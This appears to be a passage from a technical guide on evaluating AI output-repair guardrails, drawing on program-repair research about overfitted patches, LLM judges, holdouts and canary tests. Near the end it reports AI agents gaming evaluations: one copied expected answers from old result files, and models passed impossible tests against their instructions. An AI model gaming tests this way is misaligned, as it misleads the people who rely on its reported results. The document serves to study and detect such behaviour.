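Testers also have to confirm that each planted fault is a real fault. For short programming problems, they can use a stronger test suite. EvalPlus, as Wu and colleagues describe it, extends a benchmark's tests with inputs written by a language model and mutated versions of those inputs. It discards inputs that break a problem's stated conditions and takes the expected results from a reference solution. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) uses language models to plant one fault per problem, then uses EvalPlus's larger suites to identify real faults that the original tests miss. For text, a person usually has to read at least a sample,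 because a planted change may be harmless, such as deleting a warning that the next sentence repeats.

#### Faults that the checker cannot see

Even a very capable checker cannot detect a fault that leaves its input unchanged. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tests language models that judge the work of AI agents handling medical records. It starts from runs confirmed to be correct and plants one fault in each copy. If the fault doesn't change the judge's input, the judge's average verdict must be the same for the faulty and clean runs. For example, an agent might enter the wrong dose in a record but still give the expected answer, and a judge that reads only the answer cannot detect the error.

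A guardrail's checker cannot judge whether a reply is relevant if it receives the reply but not the user's question. A simple test is to keep the reply and swap the question for one the reply does not answer. If the verdict never changes, the checker is not assessing relevance.

A checker that flags everything will flag every planted fault, so the tester should also run it on the clean original of each altered text and count a catch only if it accepts the original. If the checker's verdicts vary from run to run, the tester can run it several times on both versions and compare how often it flags each.

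### Language models as judges, tested with planted faults

The most detailed results of this kind come from software design. In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) studied judges that compare a diagram of a planned program with a written description of its purpose. The diagram shows what the program must represent, such as patients and appointments, with their attributes and relationships. The researchers planted 547 faults of 11 kinds, one per diagram, and gave each diagram to six judges (three language models, each with two prompts). Another program decided whether any problem a judge listed matched the planted fault.

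The judges caught 82.4% overall, but the rate depended heavily on the kind of fault:

| Planted fault | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Attribute removed | 62.3% |
| Class (a type of thing) removed | 72.6% |
| Relationship removed | 72.8% |
| Plausible but unjustified class added | 76.5% |
| Technical attribute added | 92.6% |
| Attribute from an unrelated field added | 97.8% |

Removals were the hardest faults to catch. If text checkers share this weakness, it matters a lot for guardrails, because deleting content is an easy way to pass a check. A high overall detection rate could also hide the weakness, since adding more absurd faults would raise the average. Delcourt and colleagues suggest keeping the easy faults as a separate test of basic ability.

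The catch rate alone also made GPT-5-mini look better than it was. It caught 86.6% of the planted faults, close to GPT-5.3-Codex's 87.1%. The researchers then had people review the problems that both models reported in ten unaltered diagrams. Only 35.5% of GPT-5-mini's reported problems were valid, compared with 63.7% of GPT-5.3-Codex's. A judge that lists many problems is more likely to name the planted one by chance.

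These figures have a wide margin of error. The reviewers initially agreed on only 65% of the reported problems, and the program that matched problems to faults also made mistakes. Still, the six judges ranked similarly under planted faults and human review, with 11 of the 15 possible pairs in the same order. Planted faults are therefore a cheap way to compare checkers before paying for human review. *trajectory-judge* (2026) publishes its program for planting faults, 400 labelled agent runs and all 2,000 of the judges' verdicts so that others can repeat such a comparison.

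Kaliutau's experiment with altered claims was in effect a mutation test on prose. The judges missed many more of the alterations once a model had reworded the rest of the passage. Most planted faults are small edits to otherwise unchanged text, but many rewriters replace the whole reply. Testers who use only small edits could therefore greatly overestimate how well a checker will do in use. They can avoid this by planting the fault and then rewording the text around it.

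Just and colleagues studied only Java programs, so their results don't establish whether catching planted faults in text predicts catching real ones. A company can test this on its own data by collecting bad repairs that reviewers have found and seeing whether the checkers that score best on planted faults also catch the most of these repairs.

### What stricter checks cost

When a checker misses faults, its owner may want to make it stricter. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this with the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues. Their system first wrote tests for code that the developer's fix affected but the existing tests did not run. Then a language model wrote incorrect variants of the fix that still passed, and the system added tests to reject them.

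The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches by leading AI agents that had passed the original tests. One issue concerned passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used only a text password, so it accepted 25 patches that would fail if the password was stored as a number.

The experiment also supports using planted faults rather than coverage to decide which tests to add. Generated tests alone exposed at least one bad patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests to raise coverage increased this to 198, and adding tests to catch the planted faults increased it to 251.

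#### Tests that reject good patches

Tests written with the developer's fix at hand can require details that only that fix has. For example, one of the benchmark's original tests for the astronomy library Astropy requires an exact error message, so a patch that reports the same error in different words fails. The shop's stricter rule has the same flaw, since it rejects "thirty days".

To find such tests, the system also used variants that behaved like the developer's fix, as judged by a majority vote of three language models. If a variant failed a test, the system loosened that test. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand, found that 53 still had over-specific new tests, and corrected those tests before counting the 2,184 rejections.

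They describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. Wu and colleagues note that this is the share of tasks with a faulty new test, not the share of good patches that the tests reject. Users of the tests need the second figure, which the inspection did not measure. Without those 53 tasks, the number of rejected patches falls to 1,683, so about a tenth of the tasks account for nearly a quarter of the rejections, even after the corrections. The original tests for those tasks may have been especially weak, but some of the new tests may still be too strict.

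#### Right about one fix, wrong about others

In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error directly in tests that AI coding agents wrote for 619 software issues. The usual standard is that such tests fail on the buggy program and pass on the developer's fix. Lu and colleagues also ran the agents' tests on 82,579 other patches, about 45 correct and 89 incorrect per issue on average.

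| Agent's model | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Issues with every verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.74% | 62.19% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.12% | 76.47% | 5.49% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests met the usual standard on 59.29% of the issues, but correctly classified the developer's fix and every other patch on only 9.21%. They were the best at rejecting incorrect patches, but they also rejected half of the correct ones.

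The 9.21% figure makes the tests look worse than they are, because one wrong verdict among about 134 patches is enough to fail an issue. A suite that judged each patch correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, would get every patch right on only about 26% of issues. The differences between the top models on this measure were also not statistically significant. The two middle columns of the table are a better measure of the tests.

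The labels can also be wrong. Lu and colleagues call a patch correct if it passes the benchmark's official tests, so when a checker disagrees with a label, the official tests may be at fault. One issue concerned the web server Caddy, which failed to start if its settings listed several default addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests did not check the order but required an error when the list was empty, which the official tests do not. The issue description specified neither requirement, so a good patch could fail either set of tests.

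Over-strict tests reject correct patches when a system uses them to select patches. In one experiment that Wu and colleagues review, filtering with generated tests left a set of patches of which 47.8% were correct, but it discarded four fifths of the correct ones.

### Two scores for every checker

A checker needs two scores: the share of bad repairs it rejects and the share of valid alternatives it accepts. Both are necessary because a checker could get a perfect first score by rejecting everything, or a perfect second score by accepting everything. The Leiden verifier would have done well on the first score, although most of its flags were false alarms.

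The best balance depends on the rewriter and on how much harm mistakes do. Suppose that half of a rewriter's attempts are correct and that two checkers have the error rates of GPT-5.6 Sol's and Claude Opus 4.8's tests. Out of 100 attempts, the stricter checker accepts about 25 correct repairs and 6 wrong ones, and the more lenient one accepts about 38 and 13. The lenient checker accepts 13 more correct repairs but also 7 more wrong ones, so it is better only if a wrong repair does less than about 1.8 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

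If 90% of the rewriter's attempts are correct, the lenient checker accepts 24 more correct repairs and between one and two more wrong ones. It remains the better choice until a wrong repair does about 16 times as much harm as a correct one does good. A company that improves its rewriter may therefore have good reason to relax its checker, but it can only tell if it has measured how often the checker rejects correct repairs.

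## How to find bad repairs that have already passed

Mutation testing estimates how often a checker misses faults, but it does not show which accepted repairs are bad. To find them, program repair researchers have built detectors that look for other signs of error in patches that pass every test. Some detectors need the developer's fix for comparison. As Wu and colleagues point out, that fix exists only in hindsight, so these detectors can audit old patches but cannot check new ones. A guardrail likewise has no approved reply to compare with its new rewrite.

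### Running two versions on the same inputs

*Differential testing* runs two versions of a program on the same new inputs. It relies on a bad patch behaving differently from the other version on at least one input. An oracle then has to determine which version is right.

*Identifying Test-Suite-Overfitted Patches through Test Case Generation* (Xin and Reiss, 2017) presents DiffTGen, which compares the buggy program with the patched one. In one example, a Java function that converts text to true or false crashed on "tru". The repair tool Nopol replaced a condition that checked for an initial "Y" with one that was always true. The patched function correctly returned false for "tru" and passed its tests. DiffTGen then found the input "@es", for which the buggy version returned false and the patched version returned true. The developer's fixed program, which served as the oracle, also returned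 false, so the patch had introduced a regression.

Random inputs would often miss the differences between the original program and the patched one. If a patch changes `x < 999` to `x < 1000`, the two versions differ only when x is 999. DiffTGen therefore adds a dummy statement that runs only when the versions would take different branches, and a test generator searches for inputs that reach it.

Xin and Reiss tried DiffTGen on 89 patches that had passed their tests. They judged 10 correct because these matched the developer's fix, and considered the other 79 probably wrong. DiffTGen exposed 39 of the 79, and 34 of those contained regressions. Incomplete fixes are harder to find this way because the buggy and patched programs may give the same wrong answer, which leaves no difference to detect.

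As with GenProg, better tests ruled out bad patches but seldom led to good ones. Xin and Reiss added the new tests to the suites for the 39 bugs and ran the repair tools again. The tools eventually produced correct patches for only one bug and no patch for 36, usually because they could not make the right kind of edit.

#### Comparing a patch with the developer's fix

Ye, Monperrus and Martinez (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, used the developer's fix more directly. Their method, random testing with ground truth (RGT), generates tests that record how the fixed program behaves and rejects any patch that fails one of them. Of 381 patches that earlier researchers had judged wrong, RGT caught 274 and DiffTGen caught 143, partly because DiffTGen compares only output values and a patched program that crashes gives it none to compare. The two methods also differed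 in other settings, such as search time, and Wu and colleagues caution against attributing the whole difference to one cause.

RGT also rejected 16 of 257 patches that earlier researchers had judged correct. Ye and colleagues investigated each case and found that ten of the labels were wrong, which the researchers behind those patches confirmed. The other six were false alarms:

- In one, the test used a negative number where only a positive one made sense.
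- Two patches raised the right error from a different function.
- One patch gave 15.104412573075518 where the developer's optimised code gave 15.104412573075516.
- Two differences came from flaws in the developer's own fix. One of these patches was arguably better than the fix, because it reported an invalid value that the fix silently ignored.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) introduces PatchDiff, which applies the same idea to coding agents. Wu and colleagues review its results for 877 patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark normally skips test files that the developer's fix did not change. Running all the developers' tests exposed 68 wrong patches. PatchDiff's generated tests found 260 patches that behaved differently from the developer's fix, and 215 of these were not among the 68.

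A difference from the developer's fix is often hard to interpret. The PatchDiff paper inspected 77 of the 260 patches and classified 22 as wrong, 4 as correct and 51 as uncertain. Depending on the uncertain cases, anywhere from 29% to 95% of this sample could be wrong. Some tests used inputs whose correct result nobody had specified, and others detected incidental features of the developer's code. Text would probably produce many uncertain cases too. For example, if a reference reply mentions that refunds go back to the customer's card and a rewrite leaves this out, the policy may not make clear whether the omission matters.

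#### Asking both texts the same questions

The nearest equivalent of running two programs on one input is to ask the same question of two texts. A language model could answer each question from the draft alone, then from the repair alone, with "no answer" as a permitted reply. The studies of patches do not test this idea, but the refund example shows how it might work:

| Question | Policy | Draft | "30 days, no receipt needed" | "Refunds follow our policy" | Correct terms plus "exchange any item at any time" |
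|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long do I have to get a refund? | 30 days | 60 days | 30 days | No answer | 30 days |
| Do I need the receipt? | Yes | No | No | No answer | Yes |
| Can I exchange an opened item? | No | No answer | No answer | No answer | Yes |

The vague rewrite and the false promise about exchanges stand out. The incomplete fix shows DiffTGen's weakness. The draft and the repair give the same wrong answer about the receipt, so only the policy column reveals the error.

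The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of test inputs. Some questions should come from the policy and some from the customer's request, because a model that wrote them only from the draft would never ask about exchanges. The answers may also vary from run to run. PatchDiff handled unstable tests by running each version 20 times and counting a difference only if one version passed every time and the other failed at least once. A text comparison could similarly require the answer from one of the two texts to be the same in every run.

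### Similar where the program worked, different where it failed

PATCH-SIM, a method by Xiong and colleagues, looks for incorrect patches without using the developer's fix. It assumes that a correct patch changes how failing tests run but leaves passing tests running much as before. The patch that stopped a chart-drawing method from drawing anything does not fit this pattern, because it also changed how a passing test ran.

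PATCH-SIM records the sequence of statements that each test executes before and after the patch. If these sequences are *a* and *b*, their distance is

d(*a*, *b*) = 1 − |LCS(*a*, *b*)| / max(|*a*|, |*b*|),

where LCS is the longest sequence of statements that occurs in both, in the same order but not necessarily without gaps. If a test ran statements 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 before the patch and only 1, 2 and 5 afterwards, the distance is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4. PATCH-SIM rejects a patch if any passing test moves by 0.25 or more, or if any passing test moves at least as far as the failing tests do on average.

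PATCH-SIM also generates new inputs. No one has specified the right results for these, so it runs each one on the buggy program, finds the known test with the most similar run, and assumes the input passes or fails as that test did.

PATCH-SIM rejected 62 of 110 wrong machine-made patches and kept all 29 correct ones. It did worse on correct patches by human developers, rejecting 16 of 194. In ten of those 16, the program behaved almost exactly as before but reached its result differently, for instance by calling another method that did the same job.

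A later study found that PATCH-SIM rejected correct patches more often. Wu and colleagues report that on patches from another repair tool, it rejected 210 of 493 wrong patches but also 3 of the 10 correct ones. They also describe an experiment on how often the patch at the top of a repair tool's list was correct. Across ten tools, the top patch was correct 176 times without a filter, 127 times with PATCH-SIM, and 185 times with another filter, PRISM. A filter can raise this number by removing wrong patches ranked above a correct one, but it can also lower it by removing the only correct patch.

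#### Why closeness to a faulty original is weak evidence

A simpler detector would reject any patch that changes the program too much. Xiong and colleagues tested this on the same 139 patches, first measuring how much of the code had changed. A cut-off on this measure that rejected 56.3% of the wrong patches, as PATCH-SIM did, would also reject at least 66.7% of the correct ones. This is worse than chance, since discarding patches at random would lose only about 56.3% of the correct ones. Measuring changes in the statements executed worked somewhat better, but still rejected 43.3% of the correct patches.

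Overall closeness to the original is a poor guide because keeping the error makes a repair closer, just as keeping correct text does. The smallest edit was the wrong refund fix for the same reason. The size of a correct change also depends on the fault. Fixing a wrong date may take two characters, while correcting a reply based on the wrong policy may mean replacing nearly all of it.

PATCH-SIM did better because it required similarity only where the program had worked. No single cut-off works across different bugs, but Xiong and colleagues note that distance could still help rank several patches for the same bug.

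#### Comparing claims in both directions

A guardrail could apply PATCH-SIM's idea to text by splitting the draft and the repair into claims and marking each as kept, changed, dropped or added. This comparison would catch the repair that replaced a claim about ambiance with one about the menu.

A common automatic tool for comparing claims is a test of *entailment*. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Testing in both directions seems attractive, because new content should break entailment from draft to repair, and lost content should break it from repair to draft. But whole replies can give misleading results. Suppose the draft is a greeting followed by "You can get a refund within 60 days, no receipt needed." Read literally, the comparisons come out like this:

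| Repair | Does the draft entail it? | Does it entail the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| The correct refund terms | Yes | No |
| "30 days, no receipt needed" | Yes | No |
| The greeting alone | Yes | No |
| The correct terms plus a false promise about exchanges | No | No |

A promise of refunds within 60 days without a receipt also covers anyone who returns an item within 30 days with a receipt. The draft therefore entails the correct repair, but it also entails the incomplete fix and the deletion. Checking entailment in both directions detects the added promise, but it cannot distinguish the correct repair from the incomplete fix or the deletion.

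Checking the draft and the repair against the policy would help. The policy should entail every factual claim in the repair, and the repair should entail every claim in the draft that the policy supports. The incomplete fix fails because the policy contradicts its claim about the receipt. The bare greeting still passes both tests because it claims nothing and the policy supports none of the draft's refund terms. Catching that failure requires checking the greeting against the customer's question. Both tests also depend on the model that judges entailment, and they would need a trial on real rewrites before anyone relied on them.

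### Rules that hold for every program

Whatever its purpose, a program must not crash or misuse memory, for example by reading values it never set. *Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair* (Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues, 2017) describes Opad, a detector that uses these two rules to find bad patches. Opad makes many small random changes to existing test inputs and runs the buggy and patched programs on the results. It rejects a patch if the patched program breaks a rule on an input that the buggy program handled properly, or has more memory errors than the buggy program did.

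The comparison with the buggy program is necessary because large programs have other faults. For 53% of the bugs in the study, even a correctly patched program failed some of the same tests as the buggy version. A detector that required flawless behaviour would have rejected those correct patches.

Opad rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches, but 248 of those rejections were for a single bug in an image library. For all the other bugs, it rejected 73 of 179 wrong patches, or 41%. It also rejected correct patches for three bugs. In one case, the buggy program had always stopped before reaching an obsolete line that made it abort. The correct patch let the program reach that line, so the patch appeared to have introduced the crash.

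General rules, such as a ban on memory errors, find only the faults they describe. Java already prevents many memory errors, and when Xiong and colleagues adapted Opad to Java, it caught none of their 110 wrong patches, and only three when they gave it more test inputs.

Comparable rules for replies might forbid unfinished sentences, leftover placeholders, contradictions and totals that don't add up. Checking them takes little compute and doesn't require knowing the shop's policy. They would catch the fragment "you!" and the fictional person whose name was a placeholder, but not "Refunds follow our policy", because that sentence is well formed.

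### Classifiers trained on earlier patches

A learned classifier relies on bad patches having something in common that a model can pick up from labelled examples. Zhang and colleagues built one such detector, ComPass, from a language model called BERT. They first trained it on pairs of code fragments that look different but do the same thing, such as a loop written in two ways, to make it less sensitive to style. They then trained it on patches labelled correct or wrong. It correctly classified 88.35% of 2,274 patches.

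Accuracy depends heavily on the mix of correct and incorrect patches. Wu and colleagues describe a collection of 1,988 passing patches of which only 83 were correct, so a program that rejected every patch would be 95.8% accurate even though it couldn't tell correct patches from incorrect ones. Learned classifiers also did worse on this collection than on the patches in earlier studies, which suggests that some of what they had learned was specific to particular repair tools.

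A company could train a similar classifier on rewrites that its reviewers have judged, using harmless rewordings in place of the restyled code. Its mix would probably be the reverse, with mostly good repairs. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 accepted repairs are bad and that the classifier correctly identifies 88% of each kind. It flags 44 bad repairs and 114 good ones, so nearly three quarters of its flags are false alarms. That may be acceptable if a person reviews the flagged repairs, but not if the guardrail blocks them automatically. A new rewriting model would also make new kinds of mistakes, so the company would have to retest the classifier.

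### Is a detector better than picking at random?

Developers want to know whether a detector saves them work. In *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026) tested six detectors by how many patches a developer would have to read before finding a correct one, compared with reading the patches in random order.

If a bug has *N* patches, of which *K* are correct, and the developer reads *n* of them at random, the chance of seeing at least one correct patch is

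1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that every patch read is wrong. With five patches, two of them correct, there are C(5, 2) = 10 ways to choose two, and C(3, 2) = 3 of these contain only wrong patches. The chance of finding a correct one is therefore 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. Reading a third patch raises it to 0.9, and reading a fourth makes it certain.

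Williams and colleagues mainly used patches that ten older repair tools had produced within the same time limit. One detector crashed on more than half of these, so they compared the other five. For each of the 45 bugs with at least one correct patch, they worked out how many random picks would give a 95% chance of finding one. Random picking did at least as well as the detectors for 71% to 96% of the bugs:

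| Detector | Evidence it uses | Random at least as good, all 45 bugs | The same, for the 29 bugs with both right and wrong patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A naturalness measure | How natural the code looks | 32 | 16 |
| LLM4PatchCorrect | A language model's judgement | 34 | 18 |
| Invalidator | Behaviour when the program runs | 37 | 21 |
| Tian's classifier | Labelled examples | 38 | 22 |
| FIXCHECK | Behaviour when the program runs | 43 | 27 |

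The published percentages somewhat understate how well the detectors did. For 16 of the 45 bugs, every patch was correct, so no detector could beat a random pick. Among the other 29, random picking matched or beat the detectors for 55% to 93% of the bugs. The scoring was also strict, because it assumed that a developer would read every wrong patch the detector had kept before reaching a correct one. Even so, no detector had a lower median number of patches to read than random picking.

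The detectors also failed in opposite ways. Invalidator kept 92% of the correct patches but rejected only 35% of the wrong ones, while LLM4PatchCorrect rejected 87% of the wrong ones but kept only 45% of the correct ones. Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches but did not test the combination. On a smaller set of patches written by a language model, none of the five detectors was significantly better than chance on a measure that accounts for both kinds of error.

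Random picking does well because there are often few patches to sort. In an earlier experiment that Williams and colleagues cite, repair tools typically produced two distinct patches for a bug, few enough for a developer to read them all. For more than half of the bugs in the new study, reading at most three random patches gave an 85% chance of finding a correct one.

This argument also applies to a person choosing between several drafts of an email, but not to a live guardrail, where there is usually only one repair and nobody to read it. In an audit, reviewers instead look for bad repairs among many good ones. The formula still works if *K* is the number of bad repairs. With 50 bad repairs among 1,000, a random sample of 20 has about a 65% chance of containing at least one. A detector is worth using if the 20 repairs it ranks as most suspicious contain more bad ones than a random 20 would.

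### How reliable are human verdicts?

All these results depend on people labelling the patches correctly. In a study that Wu and colleagues review, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, and each patch received five judgements. All five agreed for 118 patches (62%).

If each reviewer independently reached the majority's verdict 91% of the time, all five would agree on only about 62% of the patches (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62). In reality, some patches were probably easy and others very hard. The disagreements therefore show that a single verdict on a difficult patch is weak evidence, but not that individual reviewers were careless. Majority verdicts mostly matched the original researchers' labels, though the reviewers did not maintain the software and could have shared the researchers' misunderstandings.

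Among the patches that Ye and colleagues re-examined, earlier researchers had judged 257 correct. Of these, 160 matched the developer's fix except in layout and comments. The other 97 required judgement, and at least 12 of them were wrong. RGT exposed ten, and Ye and colleagues found two more by reading. Two of the ten made the program run out of memory on certain inputs because they inserted the right statement one or two lines too early, which a reader could easily miss.

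Reviewers can also agree on the wrong answer. Three repair tools produced the same patch for one bug in a charting library. One research team called it correct, another wrong, and a third could not decide. Outside experts then judged it wrong. After Ye and colleagues discussed the patch with two of the teams, both teams agreed that it was correct.

Concrete evidence helped reviewers more than another general opinion would have. Five of the researchers whose labels Ye and colleagues challenged said the generated tests used inputs they had overlooked or not considered enough. Someone reviewing a rewritten reply could similarly see each question whose answer changed, next to the relevant line of the policy. The reviewer would still need to read the whole reply, because an error in both the draft and the repair would not appear among the changed answers.

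## A procedure for evaluating repair guardrails

In November 2026, Wu and colleagues published their audit of 33 studies of patch correctness. For each study they recorded five kinds of evidence, all of which apply to rewritten text as well:

| Kind of evidence | What to record for a patch | Example from the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance and exposure | Who made each test, and what the repair system learned from it | Whether the rewriter saw the rule or its verdicts |
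| Behavioural scope | Which behaviour the tests cover | The refund period, but not receipts or exchanges |
| Oracle basis and dependence | Where the expected result comes from, and what it shares with the repair system | A person with the policy, or a judge built on the rewriter's own model |
| Execution integrity | Whether the tests ran, and whether the software read their results correctly | Timeouts, unreadable verdicts and replies that skipped the check |
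| Label adjudication | How people reached a judgement, and where they disagreed | The policy line that a reviewer relied on |

Execution integrity is easy to overlook. In one of the audited studies, fixing the test-log parser changed the verdicts on 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified, without any new tests.

In the audit, a test no longer counts as held out if its verdicts help to select a patch, even if its content stays secret. The checker inside a repair loop therefore cannot also provide the final assessment. Neither can a second judge, if the company keeps adjusting the guardrail until it passes that judge's checks.

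Wu and colleagues propose a minimum record for evaluations of program repair, but they have not tested whether it leads to better decisions. The procedure here adapts that record to text and adds methods from other studies, and the combination is untested. Researchers have tried blind expert review, comparison with deletion, and frozen holdouts on text. The evidence for sealed requirements, known-good controls, and tasks with no safe repair comes from code.

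### Before the guardrail runs

Before seeing any repairs, the evaluators write down what a correct reply must do. For the kettle question, it must give the period as 30 days, say that the customer needs the receipt, and contain no false statement about the shop's terms. The evaluators also note what may vary, such as wording, order and additional true information. If they set the standard after seeing the repairs, they may unconsciously fit it to them.

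Some cases have no acceptable repair. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had language models repair small programs after updates to Python, Node.js and the database SQLite. In 7 of their 73 tasks, none of the available repairs was correct, so the right outcome was to release nothing. In another 7, the update had not affected the program. The shop could similarly include a question about gift cards that its policy does not cover. The right outcome is to refer the customer to staff, and a confident answer is wrong even if it sounds plausible.

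Chen and colleagues sort every attempt into one of four outcomes:

- **Correct completion:** the system releases a correct repair.
- **False acceptance:** it releases a wrong one.
- **False rejection:** it blocks a correct one.
- **Safe non-release:** it blocks a wrong one or declines to offer a repair.

A pass rate counts the first two as successes and the last two as failures, so a guardrail scores lower when it withholds a reply that nobody should receive.

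#### Sealing the held-out check

The held-out check can be a set of questions about each reply, with answers taken from the policy. The people who wrote the checker should not write the held-out check, and nobody should run it until the repairs are final.

The choice of cases matters more than their number. In the main experiment by Chen and colleagues, a release check that used only typical inputs accepted an average of 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input, chosen to test the change described in the release notes, reduced this to 6.5%, and the check still rejected only 1.0% of correct repairs. The shop's held-out questions should cover a customer without a receipt or one with an opened box, since another question about the period would add little.

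This advice may work less well for capable rewriters. The repairs in that experiment were combinations of prewritten code fragments. When models wrote whole programs, the extra input cut the acceptance rate only from 71.3% to 48.1% among GPT-5.6-luna's wrong programs that ran without errors on the typical input.

Held-out cases can also leak by coincidence. Chen and colleagues had a language model write up to three extra inputs per task without showing it the repairs or the hidden inputs. The release check accepted 7.0% of wrong repairs with these extra inputs, but 9.0% when three that happened to match hidden inputs were left out. The shop should therefore compare its held-out cases with the examples in the rewriter's prompt and with those it used to tune the checker.

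Before running the models, Chen and colleagues stored a cryptographic fingerprint of their design files, which would reveal any later change. A company can do the same with its rubric, cases and analysis plan. The plan should fix the number of attempts so that the company can't keep adding retries until the pass rate looks good.

### While the guardrail runs

The log should contain every attempt, including rejected ones, with the draft, the checker's findings, everything the rewriter received, the model versions and the cost. Timeouts and skipped checks need their own labels. If the company drops them from the total, its results no longer describe all the replies.

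Evaluators can use rejected attempts to measure how often the checker blocks good repairs and to try a different checker on the same rewrites, as Chen and colleagues did with several release checks. That comparison separates the checker's quality from the rewriter's, but it cannot show how the rewriter would have responded to the other checker's feedback.

The test set must include clean outputs that the checker flagged by mistake, because a set of only bad drafts cannot reveal needless edits. People have to identify the clean outputs, because model judges like those used by Mulakkayala and colleagues can find fault with most of them.

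The results of a single run can also be misleading. In the cardiology study by Masimov and colleagues, the verifier flagged 36% to 41% of the known errors in a typical run, but 71% to 80% in at least one of three runs. Evaluators should run the same cases several times and report how much the results vary.

### The blind audit

Reviewers then assess accepted repairs without knowing the checker's verdict or which system wrote the text. The sample should be random. Wu and colleagues point out that an OpenAI audit examined 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models had performed inconsistently on them. Such a sample helps identify kinds of fault, but it cannot be used to estimate how common they are in the whole benchmark.

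Evaluators can still concentrate on suspicious cases if they weight the results, as Masimov and colleagues did to estimate the error rate among accepted claims. Of 300 such claims, a second model disputed 11, and the internist found 3 of the 11 wrong. She also found 2 errors in a random 89 of the other 289. The weighted estimate is

(11/300) × (3/11) + (289/300) × (2/89) ≈ 3.2%.

Without the weights, it would be 5%.

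The test set should also include many good repairs. METR's baseline of 68% came from only 47 merged human patches, so the true figure could plausibly be between 54% and 80%. An agent with a raw acceptance rate of 34% would then have an adjusted score between 43% and 63%. METR acknowledges that its intervals leave out this uncertainty.

Each reviewer should judge the reply against the request and the policy before seeing the original draft, then compare the two for lost content and new errors. METR asked its maintainers for their main reason for rejecting a patch, their confidence and the time they took. This information helps to distinguish objections to false statements from objections to style.

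Reviewers need to be able to answer "uncertain". Forcing them to label the 51 uncertain patches in the PatchDiff sample "correct" or "wrong" would have produced a precise figure with little evidence to support it. An uncertain verdict on a reply may also show the company where its policy is unclear.

The analysis needs to account for related cases. Williams and colleagues grouped all patches by one tool for one bug, and calculated their intervals by resampling whole groups. If 60 of the shop's 200 audited replies answer nearly the same question, they provide much less information than 60 unrelated replies would.

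### Frozen holdouts and canary cases

A company that repeatedly improves its guardrail needs to keep some test cases out of the improvement process. Wahi made one fixed split of each set of test cases into a training part and a held-out part, with similar proportions of passes and failures in each. The models that revised the prompt had access only to the training part. After each revision, the system reported only the overall pass rate for the held-out part. If the training score rose but the held-out score did not, that was a warning of overfitting.

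Under the rule used by Wu and colleagues, using even that one number to choose a version compromises the holdout. A company therefore needs another set that it uses only for the final assessment.

Small holdouts provide little information because a single case can change the score substantially. Apart from the one with 19 contract cases, Wahi's holdouts had only four to eight cases each, so one case moves the score by 12 to 25 percentage points. Wahi skipped the holdout for sets of fewer than 20 cases.

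#### Cases that no honest system can pass

Wahi discovered the value of *canary cases* by accident. One test of a contract-reviewing agent mistakenly required it to flag a full stop in a standard preamble as a serious violation. No sensible reading of the contract would produce that answer, but the agent gave it because it had found old result files containing the expected answers and copied them. It scored 47 out of 47, but passed only 68.1% of the cases in a clean environment without tools.

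In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built sets of such cases by changing programming tests to contradict the written task. They told the models to follow the task, so any pass meant that a model had broken its instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set based on SWE-bench. On another set, giving it the option to stop and ask for human help reduced its pass rate from 54% to 9%. The option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate much less. These models are now old, but the result is a good reason to give a rewriter an explicit way to decline.

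For the refund shop, a canary could use a test copy of the rule that requires the words "45 days", while the rewriter receives the real policy of 30 days. If the rewriter promises 45 days, it has followed the checker instead of the policy. But an honest reply could also pass by saying "The period is 30 days, not 45 days". Zhong and colleagues ran each altered SWE-bench test on the original fix and on the unchanged code, and removed the test if either passed. The shop should likewise try its canaries on several good replies first.

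Canaries mainly detect leaked answers and broken instructions. A rewriter that never passes one may still write "Refunds follow our policy" whenever the real rule allows it. With only 20 canaries, a guardrail that passes none could still have a true pass rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Wahi notes that a system could learn to fail the canaries deliberately.

### What to measure

No single measure covers both the original fault and the damage that a repair can do. The useful set is:

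| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Pass rate after repair | Accepted repairs ÷ flagged outputs |
| Overfitting rate | Wrong repairs ÷ audited repairs, with a second figure that counts uncertain ones as wrong |
| Fault removed | Repairs without the original fault ÷ audited repairs of faulty drafts |
| Regressions | Repairs with new damage ÷ audited repairs |
| Content kept | Correct, relevant statements that survive ÷ those in the draft |
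| Needless edits | Sound drafts that the guardrail changed ÷ sound drafts that the checker flagged |
| Quality of the fallback | Fallbacks that are safe and tell the user what to do next ÷ fallbacks audited |

Evaluators should report these figures separately for each attempt number, because later attempts tend to contain more wrong repairs. They should also report how many needless edits made the reply worse, since a harmless change of wording matters little. Fallbacks need a separate sample because an audit of accepted repairs doesn't include them.

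#### Four baselines

The same flagged outputs should also go through four simpler treatments:

- **Leave unchanged:** release the draft. This shows how much of the apparent success comes from drafts that had nothing wrong with them.
- **Block:** send the fallback every time. This shows whether repair is worth its risks.
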